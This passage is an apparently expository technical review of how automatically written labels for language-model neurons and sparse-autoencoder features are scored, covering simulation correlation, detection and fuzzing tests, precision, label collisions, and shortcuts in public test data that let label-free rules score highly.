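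The swap changes the explainer and the scorer together, so it can't show which of them caused the difference. Neither model graded its own labels, so the swap also can't show how much self-grading raises scores. Separate articles can still contain copied text. Delisle and Tan removed duplicates in another experiment, where they trained classifiers on SAE features, and the same step would be worth adding to a label test.

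Keeping test examples separate from explanation examples takes a lot of text, because many features rarely fire. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. Their procedure needs 140 activating examples to explain and test a feature. In a much smaller sample, van der Ben and colleagues excluded 51% of one model's features by requiring just ten activating examples. Testing rare features on the same examples used to explain them would make the test easiest for the features with the least evidence.

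### A splitting procedure

1. Collect documents that the SAE did not train on, and group each document with its near-duplicates.
2. Assign whole groups at random to an explanation set, a revision set and a final test set. Do this once, before looking at any activations, and save the assignment.
3. Run the subject model on all three sets to get fresh activations. Fix the boundaries between strong and weak activations on the explanation set only.
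4. Count the activating examples and the distinct documents for each unit in each set. If a unit has too few, add more documents or list it as untested.
5. Write the labels from the explanation set. Use only the revision set to improve them or to choose between candidates, then freeze them.
6. Draw the test examples from the whole activation range. Compare them by program with every text that the explainer saw, including those used for revision, and publish the number of shared passages and documents. If either number is above zero, remove the shared items before scoring.
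7. Score the frozen labels once, with a model that neither wrote them nor, as far as anyone can tell, trained on labels for the same units. Then swap the explainer and scorer, repeat steps 5 to 7 with the same split, and report both results.
8. If anyone changes a label after seeing its test score, move the test documents to the revision set and collect new ones for the next test.

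## Scoring a label by simulating activations

Once the label is frozen and the test passages are clean, a researcher can measure how well the label predicts what the unit does. The oldest method, the simulation score of Bills and colleagues, is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a multi-agent system that labels polysemantic neurons, uses it to score its labels on held-out text.

### The procedure, step by step

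The explainer, GPT-4, was given five 64-token passages on which the neuron fired most strongly. The team searched 60,000 passages to find them according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), but 50,000 according to Atkinson and Feucht. The team set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to run from 0 to 10 and rounded them. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the prompt also singled out the tokens with non-zero values for neurons that fire on less than a fifth of tokens, so that GPT-4 didn't have to find them among long columns of zeros.

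Putting each token on its own line with its activation makes the prompt about four times as long as the text. Lee and colleagues instead showed the explainer the plain passage followed by a list of the active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it made no significant difference, so the token-per-line format seems to hurt mainly weaker explainers.

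Next comes the scorer, which researchers usually call the simulator in this method. Its prompt contains a few solved examples for other neurons, then the label under test, then a new passage with one token per line and the word "unknown" in place of each activation. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software looks at the point just before each "unknown" and reads off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10. It rescales them to add up to 1 and takes the expected value as the prediction:

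b = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 10·P(10).

If the simulator gives the token "stop" a 70% chance of 0, a 20% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 10, the prediction is the probability-weighted average, 2. Zhang and Wang describe the predictions as whole numbers, but only the scale is restricted to whole numbers. Taking the most likely number would give 0 here and ignore the 30% chance that the neuron fires.

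An optional calibration step then fits a straight line that converts the predictions to the scale of the real activations. Finally, the score is the Pearson correlation, which Chen writes out as OpenAI's released code computes it:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)² ].

Here a is the real activation on a token, b is the predicted activation, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens of all test passages together, so a simulator can get part of its score just by identifying which passages are active. A later section gives measurements of this problem.

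Calibrating the predictions by replacing every b with αb + β, where α is positive, doesn't change this score. Adding β shifts each prediction and the average by the same amount, so it drops out of b − b̄. Multiplying by α makes both the numerator and the denominator α times as large, because √(α²) = α. A simulator that predicts half the real strength everywhere can therefore still score 1, which means only that the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the activations. A nonlinear rescaling, such as rounding, generally does change the score.

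The slope α of the best-fitting line is negative exactly when the correlation is negative, and calibrating with a negative α reverses the correlation's sign. For example, predictions that correlate at −0.2 will score +0.2 if they are calibrated and then scored on the same data. It is safer to compute the score from the raw predictions and calibrate only for tests that need real units.

Because the formula subtracts the averages, correctly predicting a unit's average activation does not raise the score. Predictions unrelated to the activations correlate with them at about zero however often the feature fires, so I think Zhang and Wang are mistaken when they write that even random predictions correlate highly with a feature that is active on more than 90% of tokens. The score is undefined, however, if a unit is inactive on every test token, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers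 have to drop such units or give them an arbitrary score, and should report how many there were.

### The score of an over-broad label

The "don't stop" feature from the first section shows how much the score depends on the test passages. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every activation is 1 or 0 and that the simulator follows each label perfectly.

Take 20 tokens, with five firings, all on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and no other "stop". The label "the word stop" predicts exactly those five firings and scores 1.0. Now add five ordinary uses of "stop", as in "bus stop", on which the feature doesn't fire. There are 25 tokens, with five real firings and ten predicted ones, so ā = 0.2 and b̄ = 0.4. The numerator is 5 − 25 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 3. The two sums under the root are 5 − 25 × 0.2² = 4 and 10 − 25 × 0.4² = 6, so

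r = 3 / √(4 × 6) = 0.61.

The feature and the label are unchanged. A label that is too narrow scores better on the second sample than on the first. In the table below, three of the five firings follow "don't" and two follow "won't".

| Label | 20 tokens, no ordinary "stop" | 25 tokens, five ordinary "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.61 |
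| "stop" after "don't" | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On the first sample, the over-broad label ties with the exact one and scores far above the narrow one, but on the second it scores lowest. A researcher who used the first sample to choose between the two faulty labels would pick the over-broad one and see no sign of a problem.

OpenAI's usual test uses five top passages and five random ones, so it resembles the first sample. If one token in 10,000 is an ordinary "stop", the 320 random tokens have about a 3% chance of containing one. Even then, with five real firings, a single false alarm lowers the score of "the word stop" only to 0.91. The formula penalises an over-broad label only when the test passages include tokens that the label wrongly covers, and they seldom do.

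### The scores of 2023

The scores for GPT-2 XL were mostly very low, and only about one neuron in 300 had a label that reached 0.8. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 paper's average as 0.151 and reports that the most common scores in most layers were close to 0. Chen's sample of 400 neurons from the release averaged 0.160. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which was about 2% for a typical label and 64% for a label at the 0.8 threshold. The highest-scoring labels were not the most useful ones. OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and Lee and colleagues found the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons mostly in the early layers. Scores also fell as the subject model grew.

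High published scores fall when somebody repeats the work. Lee and colleagues picked random neurons with published scores above 0.35 and labelled them again with GPT-4 and OpenAI's original prompt. The new labels scored 0.23 on average. Lee and colleagues used a weaker simulator (GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct), which probably explains part of the drop. Selection must also explain some of it, since many neurons chosen for high scores got them partly by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues found near-zero reliability across draws, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

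A 2023 OpenAI experiment, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, suggests that low scores come from the neurons rather than the method. The OpenAI team started from a random direction in the activations of layer 10, wrote a label for it and simulated the label. They then held the predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to raise the correlation, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer, so the explainer and simulator could produce high scores for suitable units. But this procedure fits the unit to the score, even where the score fails to detect errors in a label, and some of these directions may have had labels as over-broad as "the word stop".

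Two comparisons with people help test whether the score is meaningful. Human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, which is reassuring because a useful score must distinguish careful work from mediocre work. The team also worried that a label might carry information that only a language model could use, so they checked which labels people preferred and found that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. This is decent evidence that the labels don't rely on hidden codes, but weaker evidence that they are true. A person judging the label "the word stop" against a page of activating examples has no more reason to reject it than the simulator has.

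The team also compared the correlation with a more direct test, ablation scoring. In this test, they ran the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. The measure of change, D, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The score is

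1 − (average D with simulated activations) / (average D with the neuron fixed at its mean).

A score of 1 means the simulated activations worked as well as the real ones, and 0 means they worked no better than a constant. This test needs calibration, because an activation of 7 on the simulator's scale may be far too large or too small for the model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applies both kinds of scoring to image models, adds two scaling parameters for the same reason.

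OpenAI found the correlation a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and mostly used it, since it takes much less compute. The agreement between the two is evidence that the correlation measures how closely the simulation matches the neuron, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. Both tests use the same predictions, and a label that is too broad passes both if the passages contain no counterexamples. Huang and colleagues later tested the labels as literal claims and found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence.

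### How the choice of passages moves the score

Bills and colleagues chose test passages in two ways. Random-only scoring uses five random passages, and top-and-random scoring adds five with the strongest activations. Random-only scoring measures how well a label describes the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text, but a neuron that rarely fires may not fire in any of the five passages. Top-and-random scoring guarantees some activity, but it penalises a missed firing more than a false alarm, so it favours over-broad labels.

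The choice between top-and-random and random-only scoring can change the result of a comparison between two models. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-2 with CRATE, a language model whose architecture is designed to make neurons more interpretable. For the 12-layer versions, top-and-random scoring gave CRATE 0.068 and GPT-2 0.063, nearly a tie. Random-only scoring gave CRATE 0.051 and GPT-2 0.027. The paper interprets the wider gap as a sign that GPT-2's neurons fire on more irrelevant text, and that top-and-random scoring partly hides this.

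Simulation scores also depend on passage length. The same paper tried a variant from the AI company Anthropic, with passages of only eight tokens drawn from across the activation range. SAE features trained on GPT-2 scored about as well as GPT-2's neurons on OpenAI's 64-token passages and clearly better on the short ones. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred is easier to predict in an eight-token passage, and the choice of length could determine whether SAE features appear to match neurons or outperform them. Scores also vary with the source of the text. For Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found average simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705 on four collections of text.

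### What the simulator can see

GPT-2 computes the activation on a token from that token and the ones before it, so a simulator should predict the activation from the same tokens. Both versions of OpenAI's method meet this condition. In the all-at-once version described above, the simulator processes the passage from left to right and predicts each activation before it processes later tokens. In the token-by-token version, each prompt ends at the token whose activation the simulator is predicting, so a 64-token passage needs 64 prompts instead of one.

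The all-at-once version needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these, so Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator. Van der Ben and colleagues instead have the scorer write out its predictions as a list of numbers. This works with any model, but each prediction becomes a single number instead of an average over possibilities, and a scorer given the whole passage first also has access to the later tokens.

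Suppose a neuron fires where a comma is likely to come next, and its label is "the token before a comma". A simulator given the whole passage will mark the tokens before the actual commas, but one that processes the text from left to right has to predict where a comma is likely, as the neuron does. The two may give the label quite different scores, so scores from different read-outs aren't comparable.

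OpenAI's all-at-once method also has a minor technical fault. It records a prediction of zero when a token merges with the line break that separates it from the previous line of the prompt. A neuron that fires on line breaks could therefore get a low score even with a perfect label.

### Fine-tuned simulators

Simulation with a general-purpose model is slow because the model has to be large and the prompt is long. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce instead trained a small simulator, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It takes a label and a passage and directly predicts an activation from 0 to 10 at each token, without solved examples or "unknown" markers.

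Choi and colleagues trained their simulator in two stages, because good training data requires accurate labels, which they didn't yet have. They trained the first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, using labels picked at random from those an explainer had written. They then used it to rank the candidate labels for another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on the top-ranked labels. They used the second simulator to choose the best of 25 labels for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately for positive and negative activations.

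On 100 neurons, these labels averaged 0.61, and labels from a human expert averaged 0.55. This apparent reversal of the 2023 result came from an uneven comparison. The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert about three, and the simulator had been trained on labels much like the explainer's. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using a prompted model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic labels still scored slightly higher, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the simulator's fine-tuning, although the difference in attempts remains.

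The same labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so a score means little without knowing which simulator produced it. The test passages also favored broad labels more than OpenAI's did, with 20 top passages for every five random ones. For both reasons, we can't tell from these scores how much labels have improved since 2023.

Changing the simulator can reverse a ranking. In the second layer of the CRATE paper's two-layer models, CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 with a 7-billion-parameter simulator (0.080 to 0.044) but lower with a 70-billion-parameter one (0.071 to 0.078). The paper reports that the change of simulator didn't affect its main conclusions.

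Fine-tuning also creates a risk, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge, that the simulator may learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and then give high scores to labels that people can't interpret. The two-stage training could strengthen such links, because the second simulator learns from labels that the first one scored highly. This simulator also began as a copy of the subject model, so it contains something close to the neuron it has to predict. A label might therefore score well partly by pointing the simulator to that neuron and only partly by describing what the neuron responds to, though nobody has shown that this happens. Anyone who publishes scores from a fine-tuned simulator should include the check with a prompted model of a different size.

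### When simulation is worth its cost

Zhang and Wang report that simulating five examples takes 74 seconds, compared with about four seconds for detection or fuzzing. They put the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million features at roughly $200,000 with older methods that relied on closed models, compared with $1,300 with EleutherAI's method. A fine-tuned simulator removes much of this disadvantage. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring one label for every neuron in their model would take 116 GPU-hours, or about $200 at the rate they paid. That estimate excludes the cost of training the simulator, so training one makes sense only for a large set of units.

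In return for its cost, simulation gives a detailed test of a label. Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels for a neuron that fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The label that listed the fragments scored 0.86, one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one about technical information scored 0.01. A test on whole passages might not separate the first two as well, since most passages that contain the fragments also contain the letters. Simulation also tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires, which yes-or-no tests ignore. For example, only a graded prediction can confirm a label such as "fires weakly on rain and strongly on hurricanes".

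Simulation suits a few dozen very important units, or a choice between similar labels that differ in which tokens they cover or how strong an activation they predict. The test passages should then include near misses, such as ordinary uses of "stop", because otherwise the labels all predict the same activations and the extra detail doesn't help distinguish them. Simulation is hard to justify for a first pass over millions of features.

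## Scoring a label by sorting examples

Researchers can test a label with less compute by asking the scorer for yes-or-no answers. They mix texts that activate the unit with texts that don't, and the scorer uses the label to tell them apart. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information for SAE features. A feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly.

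### What the scorer sees and what it answers

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five texts in shuffled order, with nothing marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each text. The prompt also contains a few solved examples, which affect how strictly the scorer applies a label. One example has the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Its sample answer accepts a text about tackles and guards, which are different positions, but rejects one about a defensive end. This example may make the scorer lenient toward labels that are only roughly right.

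In fuzzing, delimiters mark some tokens in each text, and the scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the label. In the 2024 version, EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each tenth of the activation range, then marked the active tokens in five and random inactive tokens in the other two.

The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy. EleutherAI's 2024 detection test had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have had 71% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

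Embedding scoring uses an embedding model instead of a language model that answers questions. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Paulo and colleagues embed the label as a search query and rank the test texts by their similarity to it. The score is the AUROC of this ranking, where 0.5 is chance. They used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave similar scores.

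Purity is one of four measures that *FADE* (2025) uses to grade labels, because a single measure often misleads. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes writing labels in a structured language, explains how to compute purity. An evaluator model rates how well each text matches the label, as 0, 1 or 2. The software discards the texts rated 1, so each remaining text either fits the label or doesn't. It then ranks these texts by the unit's activation and computes the average precision. For each text that fits, it calculates the share of texts that fit, up to and including that one, and then it averages these shares. If the fitting texts are in first, second and fifth place, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87.

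A high purity therefore means the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that match the label. But discarding the 1s removes borderline texts, which are often the ones that would distinguish a good label from a nearly good one. Researchers who report purity should also report how many texts they dropped.

### How the scores compare

Paulo and colleagues computed these scores for 800 labels of features in Gemma-2 9B. They also asked people to rate 81 labels on a four-point scale, which ranged from labels unrelated to the text to labels that described the active tokens. The table gives rank correlations. Its costs assume scoring 100 texts per feature with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

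| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 (all at once) or $18,700 (token by token) |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both test whether the label picks out the right tokens. Detection and embedding scoring test whether it picks out the right texts, and they correlate with each other at 0.71. Fuzzing also agrees best with the human ratings, but the raters judged how well a label fitted a marked text, which is much like fuzzing. Their scale has no obvious place for a text that the label wrongly covers, so the ratings provide little evidence about over-broad labels. A score that agrees with people may also be unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most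 stable score and fuzzing unreliable in every condition they tried.

When two scores disagree, the difference can show how a label falls short. One feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label is good enough to recognise a marked "is", but it is little use without the marks, because nearly every English text contains a verb of that kind.

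Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer sees either a marked piece of a web address or a marked word from ordinary text, so the choice is easy. In simulation, the scorer has to decide which parts of the address activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them.

Embedding scoring can underrate labels about grammar. A label about conjunctions and added information did well on simulation (0.73), where the scorer correctly chose the token "plus". It scored 0.43 on embedding, worse than chance, because a sentence about installation costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. Embedding scoring suits a quick first sort of labels about topics, but labels about grammar need a different test.

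### Strong examples, weak examples and the label that results

A label and its scores also depend on which activating examples the explainer received. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole activation range led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as well as to the idea of a buffer, and only the wider sample included enough evidence of this.

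For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse label. The label written from the strongest examples was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The label written from examples across the whole range was a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance.

Over several hundred features, these effects nearly cancel out. Labels written from examples across the whole range had a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for labels written from the strongest examples alone. For detection, the medians were 0.74 and 0.72. For embedding scoring, the strongest examples did slightly better, at 0.70 compared with 0.68. The number of examples also made little difference, with a median fuzzing score of 0.73 for ten examples and 0.76 for forty. Since the better sample differs from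 feature to feature, it makes sense to write one label from each sample and use the revision set to choose between them.

### Why a balanced test flatters a label

When a label has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the share of the texts picked using it that activate the unit depends on how rare the unit's activations are. Suppose the scorer, using the label, says "yes" to 90% of the activating texts and 10% of the non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90. On a test with 100 texts of each kind, it says "yes" to 90 activating texts and 10 others, so 90% of the texts it picks activate the unit.

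Now suppose the unit fires on one text in a thousand. In 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 activate the unit and 99,900 don't. The scorer picks 90 of the first group and 9,990 of the second, so only 90 of its 10,080 picks are right, or 0.9%. In general, if t is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, f the share of non-activating texts that it accepts, and p the share of all texts that activate the unit,

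precision = p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f].

A rate of one in a thousand is realistic, because Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the precision in this example would be 0.09%.

Two labels with the same balanced accuracy can also have quite different precision. A label with t = 0.82 and f = 0.02 scores 0.90, and so does a label with t = 0.98 and f = 0.18. For a unit that fires on one text in a thousand, the first has a precision of 3.9% and the second 0.5%. Balanced accuracy alone hides this difference, so papers should report t and f separately. AUROC hides it too, because it doesn't depend on how common the activating texts are. Average precision does depend on this, but computing it on a sample where half the texts are activating overstates it for a unit that rarely fires.

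For half of the picks to be right when t is 0.90, f has to be about 0.0009, or one false alarm in 1,100 texts. The usual tests are far too small to establish this. If a scorer makes no false alarms on 100 random texts, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and the precision as low as 3%. Showing that f is probably below 0.0009 takes about 3,300 random texts with no false alarms.

At the prices in the table, detection on 10,000 random texts would cost about 59 cents per label, which is affordable for important labels. The researcher can estimate precision directly by running the subject model on every text the scorer picks and calculating the fraction that activate the unit.

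Low precision doesn't always mean the label is bad. A scorer that mistakenly accepts 1% of unrelated texts would limit the precision of even a perfect label to about 9%, so someone should read a sample of the false alarms. Some uses also don't need high precision. Someone who sees a feature fire and looks up its label mainly needs the label to cover the feature's activations, though using the label to predict where the feature will fire requires precision as well.

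### Choosing texts that the label should reject

Random texts are the right sample for estimating f, but they rarely contain near misses, so they seldom reveal why a label is wrong. Suppose the scorer follows labels perfectly, and three-fifths of the texts that activate the "don't stop" feature contain "don't stop" while the rest contain "won't stop". Against random non-activating texts, the label "the word stop" has a balanced accuracy of almost 1.00, and the narrower "stop after don't" gets 0.80. If every non-activating text contains an ordinary "stop", the broad label drops to 0.50 and the narrow one stays at 0.80.

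The random marks in fuzzing have the same weakness. If the label is "the word stop", a marked "the" should be easy to reject. Even so, EleutherAI reported in 2024 that its scorer "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked texts. It suggested replacing an active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, or changing only the words around it. Either change would test the label better and make it harder to pass with a rule that doesn't use the label, such as Chen's middle-token rule.

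Harder texts can come from the SAE itself. EleutherAI looked for features whose directions were similar to that of the feature under test, and used the texts on which those features fired. For example, a feature for "bus stop" might supply texts that refute the label "the word stop". EleutherAI left its results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that fire together. A text on which both features fire is not a counterexample, so the researcher has to remove every text that activates the unit under test. The method also finds only the near misses for which the SAE has another feature.

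Researchers can instead look for texts of similar meaning. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to refute each label with close negatives, which are similar sentences that do not activate the feature. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and show that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity. Their own explainer writes labels in a structured format with separate components and refines them step by step in a branching search, and they found that both changes improved the labels.

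However, testing a label on close texts can unfairly penalize it for a fault in the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same properties as a feature's activating examples. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire on these texts, although people judged them similar to the originals. A known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S might not fire on "short" because another feature covers that word. A test that includes "short" would count against the label "words starting with S", but no brief label could list all such exceptions.

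In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that scores based on a written label mix up the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature, so they measure interpretability without writing labels. Someone judging labels can't do that, but can compare several labels for the same feature on the same close texts. If all the labels fail on the same items, the problem is more likely to be the feature than the labels.

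A label should be scored separately against random texts and close texts. The false-alarm rate from close texts shouldn't be used in the precision formula, because such texts are rare in ordinary use. A score against close texts also isn't comparable with a published score against random ones.

### When one label fits many features

A label can pass all these tests and still fail to identify its feature, because other features may have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. McCann reanalysed 722 features of Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features. In their notes on some of these, the researchers mentioned differences that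 the label omits, such as activity in algebra or in several languages.

McCann also measured how much information a label gives about which feature it belongs to. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical set of features. The fifteen most common labels are all about grammatical number or gender, so the sample is concentrated on a few topics. The sample also combines two models and many layers, and more than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers. A reader who knows the layer has fewer candidates to choose from, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several places. The sample size is slightly uncertain because the paper's counts for the two models add up to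 747, with one duplicate, rather than 722.

McCann expects collisions to be even more common among machine-written labels, but did not measure this. Exact matches could easily be rarer among these labels, because explainers often write whole sentences. A count of identical strings would miss the collision between "plural nouns" and "nouns referring to more than one thing", which make the same claim.

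Detection with random texts can't catch collisions. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test texts, they get the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For each feature, the researcher finds its nearest neighbours, say the eight other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. The test uses four pairs of texts for each neighbour, with one text in each pair that activates only the feature under test and one that activates only the neighbour. The scorer reads the label and estimates the probability that the feature fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates the feature gets the higher estimate.

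For the "don't stop" feature and a "bus stop" neighbour, one pair might be "don't stop now" and "we met at the bus stop". The label "the word stop" fits both equally well, so the scorer can only guess, and the score should be about 0.5. With the exact label, it would be close to 1. McCann's formula counts a tie as a failure, so a scorer that gave both texts the same estimate would score 0. Counting a tie as half a success would fix this. Two features that fire on exactly the same texts provide no pairs, and no test based on activating texts could separate them.

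McCann has not yet run this test with a language model, and estimates that it would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. A proposal that needs less computation is to divide each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This seems too crude, because a detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", a label shared by 101 features, would become 0.009 even if the label were true of all of them. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by rewording the label.

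### Checking the scorer against people

All these tests assume that the scorer understands a label as a human reader would. One way to check this is to have people do the same sorting. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new way to train SAEs, did this for a detection test scored by GPT-5-mini. Three people each worked through 30 features. For each feature, they read the activating examples, wrote their own label, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's in 97.3% of cases, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74 on average, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

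The match rate compares single answers, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features. Most of the single answers are easy. In the example prompt that Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round shapes, and nine of the 15 texts contain no word for anything round, so two careful readers will agree on those nine even if they disagree on the rest. The feature scores differ so little that a few disagreements can reorder them.

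A made-up case with the same number of answers shows how this happens. Suppose a person makes no mistakes on 7 features, one mistake on 16 and two on 7. The model gives the same answers except on 12 texts, each from a different feature in the middle group. It avoids the person's mistake on six of these texts and makes a new one on the other six. The two agree on 438 of 450 answers, or 97.3%, but their per-feature scores correlate at only 0.73.

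The match rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini can sort typical texts, but weak evidence that it can rank features or methods. Four of the five SAE types Jin and colleagues compared averaged between 0.912 and 0.924, while a single answer changes a feature's score by 0.067. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. However, two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

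Since the people in this study wrote their own labels, a disagreement could come from the label or how somebody applied it. A check of the scorer alone should give people the same labels and texts as the scorer, but not its answers or the unit's activations. At least two people should judge each item, because the scorer can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. Half of the non-activating texts should be close to the label, so that a strict and a generous reading of it give different answers. The results should include chance-corrected agreement for activating, random and close texts separately, and the correlation between the scores of whole features.

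## Checking that the score depends on the label

Even when a scorer agrees with people, it may be possible to pass its test without the label, because the way the software cuts, marks and orders the test texts may give away the answers. An explanation-free rule ignores the label and the words of the text, and uses only a token's position, which tokens are marked, and which passage a token belongs to. Chen looked for such rules in the test data of four public pipelines and found that they worked in three.

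### Three ways test data give away the answers

The GPT-2 small examples stored on Neuronpedia are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts each one around the token on which the feature fires most strongly. In a random sample of 500 features, that token was the middle one in 91.3% of activating examples. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest, without reading the label, would give an average simulation score of 0.732. For a feature that fires equally strongly on the middle token of 20 out of 25 examples, and nowhere else, this prediction would score 0.89. Real features score lower because they also fire on neighbouring tokens and their strength varies.

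The same cropping affects fuzzing. In activating texts, the software marks the active tokens, so it nearly always marks the middle one. In non-activating texts, it marks positions drawn with a fixed seed, which almost never include the middle. The rule from the first section, "answer yes if the middle token has a mark", therefore averaged 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Both averages cover 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

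To rebuild the marks, Chen had to infer which version of the pipeline's code had produced them. A wrong seed would change only where the marks fall in non-activating texts, but the rule's result depends heavily on those positions. If the positions are random instead, the rule's expected accuracy is 0.880, and it beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

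The number of marked tokens reveals whether a text is activating, whatever the seed. In activating texts, the software marks only tokens that reach 30% of the text's highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. For non-activating texts, it takes the average number of all active tokens, however weak, and rounds up, which gives 3.6 marks on average. Neuronpedia describes the random tokens as highlighted in the same proportion as in activating texts, but non-activating texts get almost twice as many marks. The rule "answer yes unless the number of marks is the one used for non-activating texts" reached 0.969.

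These shortcuts depend on the software. Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma-2 2B use 127-token windows where the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552, but the mark-count rule reaches 0.981. The current version of delphi doesn't centre its windows by default either, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in non-activating texts and rarely marks it in activating ones. The fourth pipeline, the benchmark suite SAEBench, centres its windows but shows them without marks in a detection test, so neither rule can be applied.

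OpenAI's 2023 simulation data have a different weakness. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages before the random ones. On 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token of the first five passages and 0 for every other token. This rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen thought of it after seeing the data, but it follows directly from how OpenAI built the files. GPT-4 did not receive the order of the passages, so it can't have used the rule.

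| Test data | Shortcut | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2 2B, 12 features | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, built locally, 50 features | 25th token not marked | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, 400 neurons | strongest passages first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

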